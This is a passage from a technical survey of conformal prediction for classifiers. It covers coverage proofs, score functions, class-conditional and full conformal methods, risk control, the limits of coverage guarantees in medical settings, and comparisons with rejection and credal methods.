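Suppose first that no two scores are equal. The new example's true label is then equally likely to have the lowest score of the n + 1, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. The set contains the true label exactly when its score is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens when at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank among all n + 1 scores must be k or lower. The probability of this is

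k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than one to k, so without ties the coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. With nine calibration images and α = 0.2, the set contains the true label for eight of the ten equally likely ranks.

The n + 1 in the formula accounts for the new example. With ten calibration images and a target of 90%, the formula selects the tenth smallest score, which gives a coverage of 10/11, or 91%. The ninth smallest would give only 9/11, or 82%.

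The proof does not depend on how good the classifier is or which score it uses. The guarantee is an average over random patients and random calibration sets, so it does not apply to one particular image. The classifier gives {A, B} a total probability of 0.80, which matches the 80% coverage target only by coincidence.

### Plain probability, APS and RAPS

Any score gives the same guarantee, but the choice of score affects how large the sets are and which inputs the errors occur on. The plain score, 1 minus the label probability, gives the single-threshold rule described earlier. That rule produces the smallest sets on average if the probabilities are correct.

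Romano and colleagues introduced adaptive prediction sets (APS) in 2020. In APS, a label's score is the total probability of all labels ranked above it, plus a random fraction u of its own probability. In the running example with u = 0.5, A scores 0.25, B scores 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 and C scores 0.80 + 0.06 = 0.86. The aim is to give hard inputs enough labels to reach the same coverage as easy ones.

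Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty to the APS score for every rank beyond a chosen cutoff, which discourages long lists of improbable labels. A later variant, SAPS, uses only the highest probability and the ranks of the other labels.

The table shows the difference in the earlier clinic example, which has four equally common groups of images. It assumes accurate probabilities, a very large calibration set and a coverage target of 90%. RAPS here adds a penalty of 0.2 for each rank after the first.

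| Top probability in group | Plain: labels | Plain: coverage | APS: labels | APS: coverage | RAPS: labels | RAPS: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1 | 98% | 0.92 | 90% | 2 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 90% | 1 | 90% | 2 | 94% |
| 0.74 | 2 | 82% | 3.17 | 90% | 2.21 | 83.5% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 92% | 2.83 | 90% | 2.29 | 83.5% |
| **Average** | 1.75 | 90.5% | 1.98 | 90% | 2.13 | 90% |

The plain score gives the smallest sets, but almost half of its errors fall on the third group. APS covers all four groups equally, which requires returning an empty set for 8% of the easiest images, because always returning one label would cover them too often. With this strong penalty, RAPS returns about two labels for every image, much like a top-2 rule. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) uses a weaker penalty that adds 0.01 for each rank after the fifth. With that penalty, RAPS would return the same sets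 as APS here, because there are only five labels.

In practice, a classifier's probabilities are inexact, especially for the many unlikely labels in a large label set. Boman (2026) compared scores in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* by averaging the set size over error rates from 0.1% up to the network's own error rate. ViT-B16 is more accurate than ResNet-50 and has a different design.

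| Score | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label distance | 8.5 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 1.14 |
| APS | 15.5 | 25.8 | 6.7 | 1.19 |
| RAPS | 9.9 | 11.4 | 4.9 | 1.35 |
| SAPS | 9.6 | 11.1 | 4.8 | 1.26 |
| Mean distance | 8.5 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 1.08 |

Label distance, which is closely related to the plain score, measures the angle between the network's probabilities and a prediction that puts all the probability on the candidate label. Mean distance compares the network's output with its average output for calibration images of that label. Mean distance was the best score in most of the tests, which suggests that the usual scores don't use all the useful information in the network. RAPS and SAPS each used one parameter setting for all datasets, so tuning might improve them.

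Boman also found that APS and its variants gave smaller sets with u fixed near zero. The original argument for a random u was that coverage would otherwise miss its target. Boman points out that calibration already prevents this, because the threshold adjusts to any score.

The advantage of RAPS over APS is not consistent. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* reports these average set sizes:

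| Error rate | ImageNet: APS | ImageNet: RAPS | CIFAR-100: APS | CIFAR-100: RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 2.5% | 11.7 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 16.4 |
| 1% | 39.1 | 37.0 | 25.8 | 30.9 |

The error rate affects set size far more than the choice between these two scores does. Reducing it from 10% to 1% makes the ImageNet sets more than 20 times as large. The paper's own method multiplies each score by a measure of how familiar the input is, computed from the network's raw outputs. On CIFAR-100 at a 1% error rate, this cut the average RAPS set from 30.9 labels to 23.6 without affecting the guarantee.

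*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) describes a trade-off between the plain score and APS, which has better coverage across subgroups of the data but larger sets. The plain score therefore suits users who want short lists and can accept error rates that differ between subgroups. If hard cases matter most, the extra labels from APS may be worth reading.

### A separate threshold for every label

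None of these scores guarantees coverage for patients with a particular condition. Class-conditional calibration does. It repeats the procedure for each label y, using only the n_y calibration examples that have that label, and takes the ⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of their scores as the threshold for y. The same proof then applies within each label, so that

P(Y ∈ Γ(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every y.

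For 90% coverage, each label needs at least nine calibration examples of its own. A label with fewer has no finite threshold, so the classifier has to include it in every set. The five conditions therefore require at least 45 images, and the 1,000 categories of ImageNet require at least 9,000. Thresholds based on so few examples would be very conservative.

Many datasets have too few held-out examples of rare labels because training uses up most of them. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports that the median species has three held-out photographs in Pl@ntNet-300K and two in iNaturalist-2018, which has 8,142 species. At a 90% target, at least half of all species would therefore be in every prediction set, which is more than 500 names for Pl@ntNet-300K and more than 4,000 for iNaturalist.

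A category with just enough examples also ends up in many sets where it doesn't belong. Boman tested class-conditional calibration on a version of CIFAR-100 in which ten of the 100 categories had only a tenth of their usual images. Each rare category accounted for about 0.1% of the test images but appeared in 7% to 28% of the sets, depending on the score used.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) proposes two compromises. One uses a weighted average of each label's own threshold and the shared threshold, with a weight the user chooses. This lowers the guaranteed overall coverage from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, although coverage stayed close to 1 − α in the paper's experiments.

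The other compromise divides each label's probability by how common the label is. If the probabilities are correct, a threshold on this ratio gives the highest possible coverage, averaged equally over labels, for a given average set size. In the running example, if A to E account for 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% of patients, the ratios are 1.0 for A and B, 0.8 for C, 1.25 for D and 3.0 for E. E now ranks first, despite its probability of 0.03, because the image makes it three times as likely as usual. Calibration still guarantees overall coverage, but not coverage for any individual label.

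Octadion and colleagues set thresholds for labels that have no calibration examples. The last layer of a neural network has a list of weights for each label, and labels with similar weights tend to be easy to confuse. The researchers use such features to predict how far a label's threshold should differ from the shared one. They learn this relationship from labels that have data, then shrink the predicted differences to about a tenth of their size because a single large error can ruin a label's coverage. A final calibration step restores the overall guarantee for the labels that have data.

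The method was tested on ImageNet with all calibration images for 300 categories deleted. The lowest coverage among these categories rose by 5.8 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval of 0.6 to 11.0 points, and average set size did not increase. None of eight other methods showed a clear improvement. On iNaturalist the method made no difference, and with fewer than about 35 test images per category, even thresholds chosen using the test labels showed no measurable gain in the worst category.

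### Full conformal prediction

Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for training and fewer for calibration. A small calibration set makes coverage unpredictable. Boman notes that once the calibration set is fixed, coverage on future inputs follows a known beta distribution if no scores tie. With nine calibration images and α = 0.2, coverage averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 999 images, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

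Full conformal prediction, the original version, uses every labelled example for both purposes. For a new input, it goes through the candidate labels one at a time:

1. Add the new input to the labelled data, as if the candidate were its true label.
2. Train the classifier on all n + 1 examples.
3. Compute the scores of all n + 1 examples with this classifier.
4. Keep the candidate if its score is no higher than the k-th smallest of them, with k as before.

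When the candidate label is the true one, the new example is exchangeable with the others. If the order of the data doesn't affect the trained model, the new example's score is again equally likely to have any rank, so the same proof applies.

The drawback is the amount of computation. The five-condition classifier would need five rounds of training for each patient, and an ImageNet classifier would need 1,000 for each photograph. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) estimates that this would take about 500 seconds per photograph, even when only the last layer of the network is trained. The paper reduces this to about 30 milliseconds in two steps.

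First, they replaced gradient-based training with a simpler classifier on top of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The classifier describes each category by the average of its images' features and assumes that images vary around that average in the same way in every category. Adding one image requires only a small update to these statistics, which cut the time to 0.33 seconds. Second, they used CLIP's text descriptions to rule out implausible labels, such as "toaster" for a photograph of a husky. This step is itself a split conformal predictor with an error rate of 0.5%. The full procedure then runs on the remaining labels with an error rate of 9.5%, so the overall error rate is at most 10%.

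The researchers compared the methods on 11 image datasets, with an average of 16 labelled images per category and a coverage target of 90%. They drew the labelled images 50 times. The last column gives the share of these runs in which coverage was at least 89.5%.

| Method | Mean set size | Median set size | Sets with one label | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 2.2 | 2.1 | 64.0% | 77.1% |
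| Full | 2.2 | 1.8 | 69.3% | 77.6% |
| Full, after ruling out labels | 2.3 | 1.9 | 68.1% | 81.8% |

The full procedure returns more single labels, but its sets for difficult images are larger, so the mean set size barely changes. Its main benefit is steadier coverage. Part of the improvement in the last row comes from adding the two error rates, which makes the method slightly too cautious.

The procedure for ruling out labels keeps the coverage guarantee, but the fast classifier breaks it because one of its settings comes from the calibration images alone, so the new image is treated differently from the others. Versions without this shortcut gave similar results, which suggests that the shortcut does little harm. However, with only four labelled images per category, coverage averaged 88.2%, and recomputing the classifier from scratch for every candidate label did not correct this.

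The plain score also produced smaller sets than APS, averaging 2.3 labels rather than 3.3 under comparable conditions on ten of the datasets. On ImageNet, APS raised the time per image from about 30 to 220 milliseconds because it has to sort the labels for every candidate.

### Conformal risk control

Coverage counts every missed label equally. Conformal risk control limits the expected value of another loss, such as a penalty that depends on which condition was missed, or the share of a patient's findings that a report leaves out. The loss must have a known maximum and must never increase when a looser threshold makes the sets larger.

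The argument extends the one for coverage. If we knew the new example's loss at each threshold, we could choose the strictest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples was at most α. By exchangeability, the new example's expected loss at that threshold would also be at most α. We don't know its loss, so we assume the maximum, B, and choose the strictest threshold for which

(sum of the n calibration losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

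This threshold is never stricter than the one we would have chosen with full knowledge. Loosening the threshold cannot raise the loss, so the expected loss stays at or below α.

Suppose the loss for missing the true condition is 1, whatever the condition is. With nine calibration images and α = 0.2, the calibration losses can total at most 1, so the threshold can leave out one true label. The threshold is therefore 0.74, as in split conformal prediction.

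Now suppose that missing E counts as a loss of 1, but missing any other condition counts as 0.4. If none of the three highest-scoring calibration images shows E, the threshold can leave out two true labels, with a total loss of 0.8, but not three, which would bring the loss to 1.2. The threshold then drops to 0.60, and the running example gets {A} instead of {A, B}. But if the image with a score of 0.93 shows E, leaving out that label alone gives a loss of 1, so the threshold stays at 0.74. The limit applies to the average loss over all patients, so it does not guarantee any particular coverage for patients with E.

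Some useful losses, such as selective risk, can both rise and fall as the threshold changes. In the earlier table of ten images, accuracy on the answered images fell to 75% after the fourth image and climbed to 88% after the eighth. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) handles such losses by splitting the standard proof into two parts. The first part shows that, for a loss that never rises, the choice of threshold is stable when one example is removed. The second shows that this stability is enough to control the expected loss, so the threshold can also be chosen in other stable ways.

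*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead chooses the threshold from a finite list. It proves that the expected loss is at most α plus an excess term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and grows only slowly with the length of the list. To keep the expected loss within a chosen limit, the user sets α to that limit minus the excess term. This result requires independent examples from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

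### Conformal prediction as a hypothesis test

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, explain why the method applies so widely. They treat each candidate label as a hypothesis about the new example. If the candidate is the true label, the new example and the calibration examples are exchangeable, so a score unusually high compared with the calibration scores is evidence against that candidate.

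A permutation test measures that evidence with a p-value, the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as high as the candidate's, counting the candidate itself. The conformal set contains every label with a p-value above α. For the running example and the nine calibration scores:

| Label | Score | Scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.70 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |
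| C | 0.88 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.95 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.97 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |

At α = 0.2, only A and B have p-values above α. At α = 0.1, C does too. The prediction sets are the same as before.

Tibshirani and colleagues use this connection to give a short proof of a known result: every method with guaranteed coverage for all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction. If any n + 1 labelled examples are shuffled at random, the resulting sequence is exchangeable, so the method's guarantee must hold for it. The method can therefore leave out the last example's true label in at most a share α of the possible orders. Any rule that meets this limit for every collection of examples is a permutation test with some score, and is therefore conformal prediction with that choice of score.

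The result does not cover methods that assume more about the data. For example, the standard prediction interval for linear regression assumes normally distributed errors with constant variance, which lets its coverage hold for each input separately. The proof also requires the method to work for all exchangeable data, so it fails if the method has to work only for independent examples from a single distribution, which is a smaller class.

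The testing view also shows that, among all methods with guaranteed coverage for exchangeable data, the score 1/p gives the smallest sets on average, where p is the true probability of the candidate label given the input. This holds for a calibration set of any size, provided that the method breaks ties at random and every label has a probability above zero. The plain score, 1 − p, puts labels in the same order and produces the same sets, so it is also optimal for average set size when the probabilities are exact. With estimated probabilities, another score can do better, as mean distance did in most of Boman's tests.

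## What the coverage guarantee leaves out

A conformal predictor with a 90% target produces label sets that include the true label at least 90% of the time, averaged over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn and all the patients who might arrive. But coverage can fall well below 90% for the one calibration set the hospital uses, for patients with a particular diagnosis, or for predictions with a single label, which doctors are likely to rely on most. This can happen even if the distribution of patients never changes.

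### The luck of one calibration set

Suppose a hospital calibrates with ten images and a 90% target. The rule k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ gives k = 10, so the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage on future patients will be below 85% if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of the score distribution, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) found almost the same figure. They trained a network to recognise nine types of colon tissue in microscope images, then calibrated it repeatedly with different small sets of images. With ten images, average coverage was above 90%, as the theory guarantees, but 19% of the calibrations gave less than 85%. The spread was narrower with 50 images, and the shortfall disappeared only with 200.

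The beta distribution that coverage follows after one calibration, when no scores tie, has parameters k and n + 1 − k. For a 90% target, this gives:

| Calibration examples | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage reached with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 19.7% | 79% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 11.2% | 85% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 1.5% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | under 0.01% | 89% |

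The last column gives a different kind of guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage on all future inputs is at least a stated level. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves this for independent examples from one distribution. Kladny and colleagues consider the guarantee useful only for very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for a user who can accept 87% coverage instead of 90%, since 200 calibration examples are then enough.

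A user who wants the full 90% can choose a higher threshold. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, uses the beta distribution to find the lowest threshold that keeps the chance of falling short within a chosen limit. With 100 calibration examples and a limit of 10%, this is the 95th smallest score instead of the usual 91st. In simulations, coverage on the next 100 inputs fell below 90% in 41% of runs with the usual threshold and in 9.6% with the corrected one. The higher threshold also makes the sets larger. On Tox21, a collection of chemicals tested for toxicity, with two possible labels per test, the average set grew from 1.41 labels to 1.54, compared with 1.78 under an older, cruder correction.

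### How many examples a strict target needs

For a target error rate of α, the classifier needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples. With fewer, it has to return every label. If the target is one error in a thousand, the minimum is 999. With exactly 999 examples, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so one mislabelled image could make the sets so large that they are nearly useless.

Even 999 examples guarantee 99.9% coverage only on average. For a 90% chance that actual coverage is at least 99.9%, the hospital needs 2,302 examples, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.1. If the limit has to hold separately for a condition that affects one patient in a hundred, the hospital would need about 99,900 labelled patients to find 999 with the condition.

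Keeping sets from being much larger than necessary takes even more calibration data. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), which also gives guarantees that hold with a chosen probability over calibration sets, suggests about 1,000 examples for an error rate of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. These examples can't be used for training, so *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends using the beta distribution to find the smallest calibration set that keeps coverage close enough to the target.

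### Averages that hide a group

A very large calibration set removes the luck of the draw, but coverage remains an average over patients. If 80% of a clinic's patients belong to a group with 98% coverage and the other 20% to a group with 58%, overall coverage is

0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 58% = 90%.

The clinic meets its target even though the smaller group's sets omit the true condition more than 40% of the time. That error rate could be as high as 50%, because a group that makes up a share π of all patients can have an error rate of up to α/π. A group that makes up 10% of patients or less could have no coverage at all.

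Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found such a pattern in photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and below it for the other six, including melanoma.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every patient

Conditional coverage would remove this problem by requiring 90% coverage for each input separately. Vovk, building on work by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can usefully guarantee this with finite data and no assumptions about the distribution when each exact input has zero probability, as with detailed images or continuous measurements.

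The argument compares two possible worlds. In the first, a method usually leaves condition E out of the set for some image. The second is identical, except that this image and a tiny neighbourhood of similar ones always show E. A finite dataset will almost certainly contain no image from the neighbourhood, so the method usually leaves E out in the second world too, and its coverage for that image is far too low. To guarantee 90% coverage for the image in every possible world, the method must include E at least 90% of the time. The same holds for A, B, C and D, so the average set has at least 4.5 of the five labels. A method could meet the guarantee with sets of that average size without using the image at all, by returning all five labels 90% of the time and none otherwise.

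Each of the three conditions matters. If the input is a short questionnaire and the same answers recur often, a hospital can calibrate on earlier patients who gave exactly those answers. If the label probabilities change smoothly between similar inputs, a method can learn from neighbouring inputs, and coverage for each input can approach the target as data accumulate. But a hospital can't confirm from a finite sample that the probabilities change smoothly enough.

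A natural compromise is to require coverage only for groups above a certain size. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider a 95% guarantee for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Raising overall coverage to 99.5% achieves this, because even if all the errors fell on one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. They prove that, for numerical predictions, essentially no method does better. The requirement is so demanding because it includes groups of patients with nothing in common.

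Naming the groups in advance makes the problem manageable. If they don't overlap, the hospital can calibrate separately in each, as class-conditional calibration does for labels, and the usual proof applies within each group. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for every group and give each patient the loosest threshold from the groups they belong to. This works well if the list of groups is simple relative to the amount of data.

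Calibrating each group separately requires more data. Two sexes, four age bands and five hospitals make 40 groups. With a 90% target, each group needs at least 9 calibration images, or 360 in total. For coverage in every group to be as steady as in the 200-example row of the table above, the total rises to 8,000. Rare groups will take far longer to reach 9 or 200 images. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with that much data might do better to use it to train a more accurate classifier.

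### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, checked coverage for high-risk groups in two long-running studies of ageing and dementia. Their models forecast brain and memory measurements one, two and four years ahead, and they used conformal prediction to put a band around each forecast. The bands are ranges of numbers instead of sets of labels, but the calibration works the same way. A visit counted as covered only if all of its measurements fell within their bands.

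The paper's main result is that coverage was too low in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. According to the abstract, all of these failures occurred with the usual method, which uses a single threshold for everyone. But in the detailed results, that method has a failure rate of 44%, and using a separate threshold for each group has a failure rate of 71%. The count of 57 fits the number of combinations in which at least one of the two methods fell more than a percentage point short.

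The next table gives coverage for four groups from one of the studies, where the target was 90%. The last column compares the width of the repaired bands with the width of a single band for everyone.

| Group | One threshold | Separate thresholds | After repair | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the risk gene APOE4 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% | 1.6 |
| More severe dementia symptoms | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 2.1 |
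| Aged 80 or over | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% | 1.4 |
| Men | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 1.0 |

Some of these groups are small. The 82.5% for severe symptoms is 33 of 40 visits, so chance could account for part of the gap. The average over all the groups defined by genes or symptoms is firmer evidence. With one threshold, it was 6.1 percentage points below target (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). Groups defined by sex, age, education or race met the target on average, but some fell short, including the oldest patients, who were about 5 points below it.

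Zhong and colleagues identify two causes of low coverage within a group. A single threshold, set for the whole population, is too low for a group whose forecasts have unusually large errors, and more data doesn't fix this. Separate thresholds do, but their coverage falls short when a group has few calibration patients, partly because of a choice the researchers made. When there are too few examples, standard conformal prediction keeps its guarantee by returning an infinitely wide band, the equivalent of returning every label. The researchers considered such a band useless at the bedside and used the largest observed score instead, which gives coverage of only n/(n + 1) for a group with n calibration patients.

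Their repair has three steps:

1. Set a separate threshold for each group.
2. Train the model ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the patients, and pool the scores of the left-out patients. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per group from about 17 to 78.
3. If a group's threshold is still stricter than the one for the whole population, use the population's.

After the repair, 91% of the high-risk groups reached their target, and the median width was 1.2 times that of the single band. But pooling weakens the formal guarantee. With a 90% target, the guaranteed overall coverage is slightly less than 80%, although measured coverage was much higher. Coverage was also below target for some patients with two risk factors. For APOE4 carriers with severe symptoms, a group with about 12 calibration visits, it was 91% against a target of 95%.

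### Looking for weak spots without naming groups

A hospital may not know which groups to check. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows how much the ordinary guarantee already implies about individual inputs. For any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With a 90% target and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of patients have coverage of at least 50%, because if more than 20% had lower coverage, the average error would exceed 10%. This bound needs no assumptions beyond the ordinary guarantee, but it is weak and doesn't identify the other 20% of patients.

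Colombo derives a tighter bound from the variance of coverage between inputs, but this variance has to be estimated. On CIFAR-10 with a 95% target, the estimates were 0.007 or 0.008 for all four methods tested. They were based on the share of covered examples among each image's roughly eight nearest neighbours. With so few neighbours, chance alone produces a variance of about 0.006, so these estimates can't show whether one method covers inputs more evenly than another.

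A more sensitive test is to train a second classifier to predict, from the input, whether the set will contain the true label. If coverage is 90% for every input, nothing can beat the constant prediction "90%". Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, turn the amount by which the second classifier beats the constant into an estimate of how far coverage typically strays from the target. They tested it on artificial data with eight features, only one of which affected coverage, using 1,500 test examples:

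| Measure | Uneven coverage | Perfectly even coverage |
|---|---|---|
| True average deviation from 90% | 9.8 points | 0 |
| Second classifier | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Deviation between clusters of similar inputs | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst slice of the data | 74% | 79% |

The two older measures, in the last two rows, hardly distinguish the cases. Clustering missed the problem because seven of the eight features were irrelevant. The search for the worst slice raised a false alarm because some of the many slices will look bad by chance.

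The new test takes only about 2.4 seconds per 1,000 examples with a fast classifier, but it needs labelled examples beyond those used for calibration. On average, it underestimates the true deviation because the second classifier may miss a pattern. A result near zero is therefore weak evidence that coverage is even.

In *CLEAR*, Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) correct uneven coverage in predictions of numbers by widening the interval where either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty is high, with the balance between the two chosen from data. Over 17 datasets, the intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those of two baselines that each used one kind of uncertainty. The main version trains 100 copies of the model, and coverage for each input reaches the target only as the data grow without limit and the models converge to the truth. Such narrowing is not typical. In Braun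 and colleagues' comparison of conformal methods, more even coverage often came with larger sets.

### Errors among single-label answers

A 90% coverage target does not guarantee that sets with one label are 90% accurate, even though they look like confident diagnoses. Suppose three classifiers each examine 100 patients who are either healthy or ill. The first and third rows are Mehrtens and colleagues' examples.

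| Right single label | Wrong single label | Both labels | Coverage | Accuracy of single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 89% |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 90% | 80% |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 0% |

A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all the errors are in the other sets. In the last row, every definite answer is wrong, but the guarantee still holds.

*Classification with Reject Option* gives the general formula for problems with two labels. The error rate among single-label sets is

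(α − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

With more than two labels this is an upper limit, because larger sets can also miss the true label. In the clinic example with four groups of images, the plain score with a 90% target gives single labels to the two easiest groups, which make up half the images. Overall error is 9.5%, so the limit for those images is 9.5%/50% = 19%, while their actual error rate is 6%. Single labels usually have a lower error rate than average, but Mehrtens and colleagues point out that this is due to the classifier's confidence scores, not to conformal prediction.

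The formula is practical because it needs no labels for the new patients. If a classifier with a 90% target returns 20 empty sets and 600 single labels for 1,000 patients, the estimated error rate among the single labels is (100 − 20)/600 = 13%. But this assumes coverage is exactly 90%. If an unlucky calibration set has lowered coverage to 85%, the error rate is (150 − 20)/600 = 22%.

Separate thresholds for each label don't solve the problem either. Zwart calibrated this way for a Tox21 test in which about 15% of chemicals had the rarer label, and then checked the sets on fresh data. Coverage was above 90% for both labels. The table shows what share of all chemicals received each kind of set:

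| True label | Right single label | Wrong single label | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 58.1% | 7.0% | 20.1% |
| Rare | 10.6% | 1.1% | 3.1% |

Only 2% of the single-label sets that named the common label were wrong, compared with 7.0/(7.0 + 10.6) = 40% of those that named the rare one. Chemicals with the common label are so numerous that mistakes on 8% of them produced about two wrong rare-label answers for every three correct ones. A doctor reading single-label sets for a rare disease would have the same problem.

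Zwart's remedy is to fix the thresholds first and then count the errors of each kind on a separate labelled sample. This measures the error rate without limiting it, whereas methods such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's choose the threshold to limit selective risk directly. Zwart's approach also needs more labelled data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of single-label answers are wrong, a hospital would have to check 299 of them and find no errors.

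## Conformal prediction compared and combined with the other methods

Conformal prediction limits an average error rate and works even when the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Chow's rule, utility-based sets and credal classifiers are designed to make a good decision for each input, which requires stronger assumptions. In the table, "extra data" means data beyond the classifier's training data.

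| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | Extra data | Cost per input | Response to lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Lowest expected cost | Exact label probabilities | None | One comparison | Only if the top probability falls |
| Threshold with a limit on selective risk | Error rate among answers below the limit, with a chosen probability | Independent examples from one distribution | Labelled examples | One comparison | Only if the confidence score falls |
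| Utility-based sets | Highest expected utility | Exact label probabilities, and a utility that fits the user | None | Sorting the labels | Only if the probabilities even out |
| Credal classifiers | Set includes the most probable label | Credal set contains the true label probabilities | None, but often several trained models | Several predictions, sometimes a linear program per label | More labels when the credal set widens |
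| Split conformal prediction | Average coverage of at least 1 − α | Exchangeability | At least 1/α − 1 labelled examples | One comparison per label | Larger sets overall if the classifier is poor, but not necessarily for an unfamiliar input |

A hospital can make exchangeability plausible by drawing its calibration patients at random from the people it treats, but it has no comparable way to make its label probabilities exact.

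### What {A, B} means under each method

The methods give these answers to the running example:

| Method | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | A refusal costs 0.3 | Refuse |
| Chow's rule | A refusal costs 0.6 | A |
| Utility-based set | u65 | {A, B} |
| Credal classifier | Three networks | {A, B} |
| Conformal prediction | Nine calibration images, 20% error | {A, B} |
| Conformal prediction | Nine calibration images, 10% error | {A, B, C} |

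Three methods return {A, B}, for unrelated reasons. Under u65, the pair has a slightly higher expected value than A alone. The credal classifier returns it because the networks disagree about whether A or B is more probable. In conformal prediction, A and B are the labels whose scores fall below a threshold set by nine other patients. Changing one ingredient at a time separates them:

| Change | Utility-based set | Credal classifier | Conformal set, 20% error |
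|---|---|---|---|
| None | {A, B} | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| A correct pair is worth 0.60 instead of 0.65 | {A} | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| All three networks give the average probabilities | {A, B} | {A} | {A, B} |
| One calibration image scores 0.69 instead of 0.74 | {A, B} | {A, B} | {A} |

The probability that the patient has A or B is 0.80 if the averaged label probabilities are exact, and at least 0.78 if the credal set contains the true probabilities. Conformal prediction guarantees 80% coverage without either assumption, but only on average over patients and calibration sets.

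### Tests on the same data

Mortier and colleagues compared utility-based sets with conformal prediction, and Nguyen compared credal classifiers with sets chosen from a single distribution. Both scored the results by utility, which favours methods that maximise it.

*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* compared scores for deciding which images to reject, based on the network's probabilities, the size of the conformal set, or the conformal p-values of all the labels. One of the p-value scores averages the logarithm of the set size over every possible error rate. The researchers rejected the most uncertain images first, up to 90% of all images, and averaged the accuracy on the rest. The table gives that average as a percentage, for conformal sets based on the plain score.

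| Score used for rejection | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label probability | 87.3 | 96.7 | 85.3 | 86.9 |
| Set size at 1% error | 84.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| Set size at 10% error | 86.1 | 91.4 | 84.3 | 87.1 |
| Log set size, averaged over error rates | 87.3 | 97.8 | 85.1 | 88.1 |

Set size at a single error rate is a coarse score because many images tie. On Caltech-101, where the network is very accurate, most sets at 10% error probably have one label, so set size does little to help identify which images to reject. Averaging set size over error rates removes most ties. The averaged size beat the top probability by about one point on two datasets and did no better on the other two.

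When APS, RAPS or SAPS replaced the plain score, the top probability did better than every p-value summary in all seven tests. The plain score ranks the labels by probability, so the gains in the table come from using the less likely labels, not from new information in the calibration set. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to a classifier, but these results give little reason to expect that it also improves the ranking.

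None of these three studies compared all four methods (rejection, utility-based sets, credal classifiers and conformal prediction), so they do not support an overall ranking.

### Whether a conformal set expresses a belief

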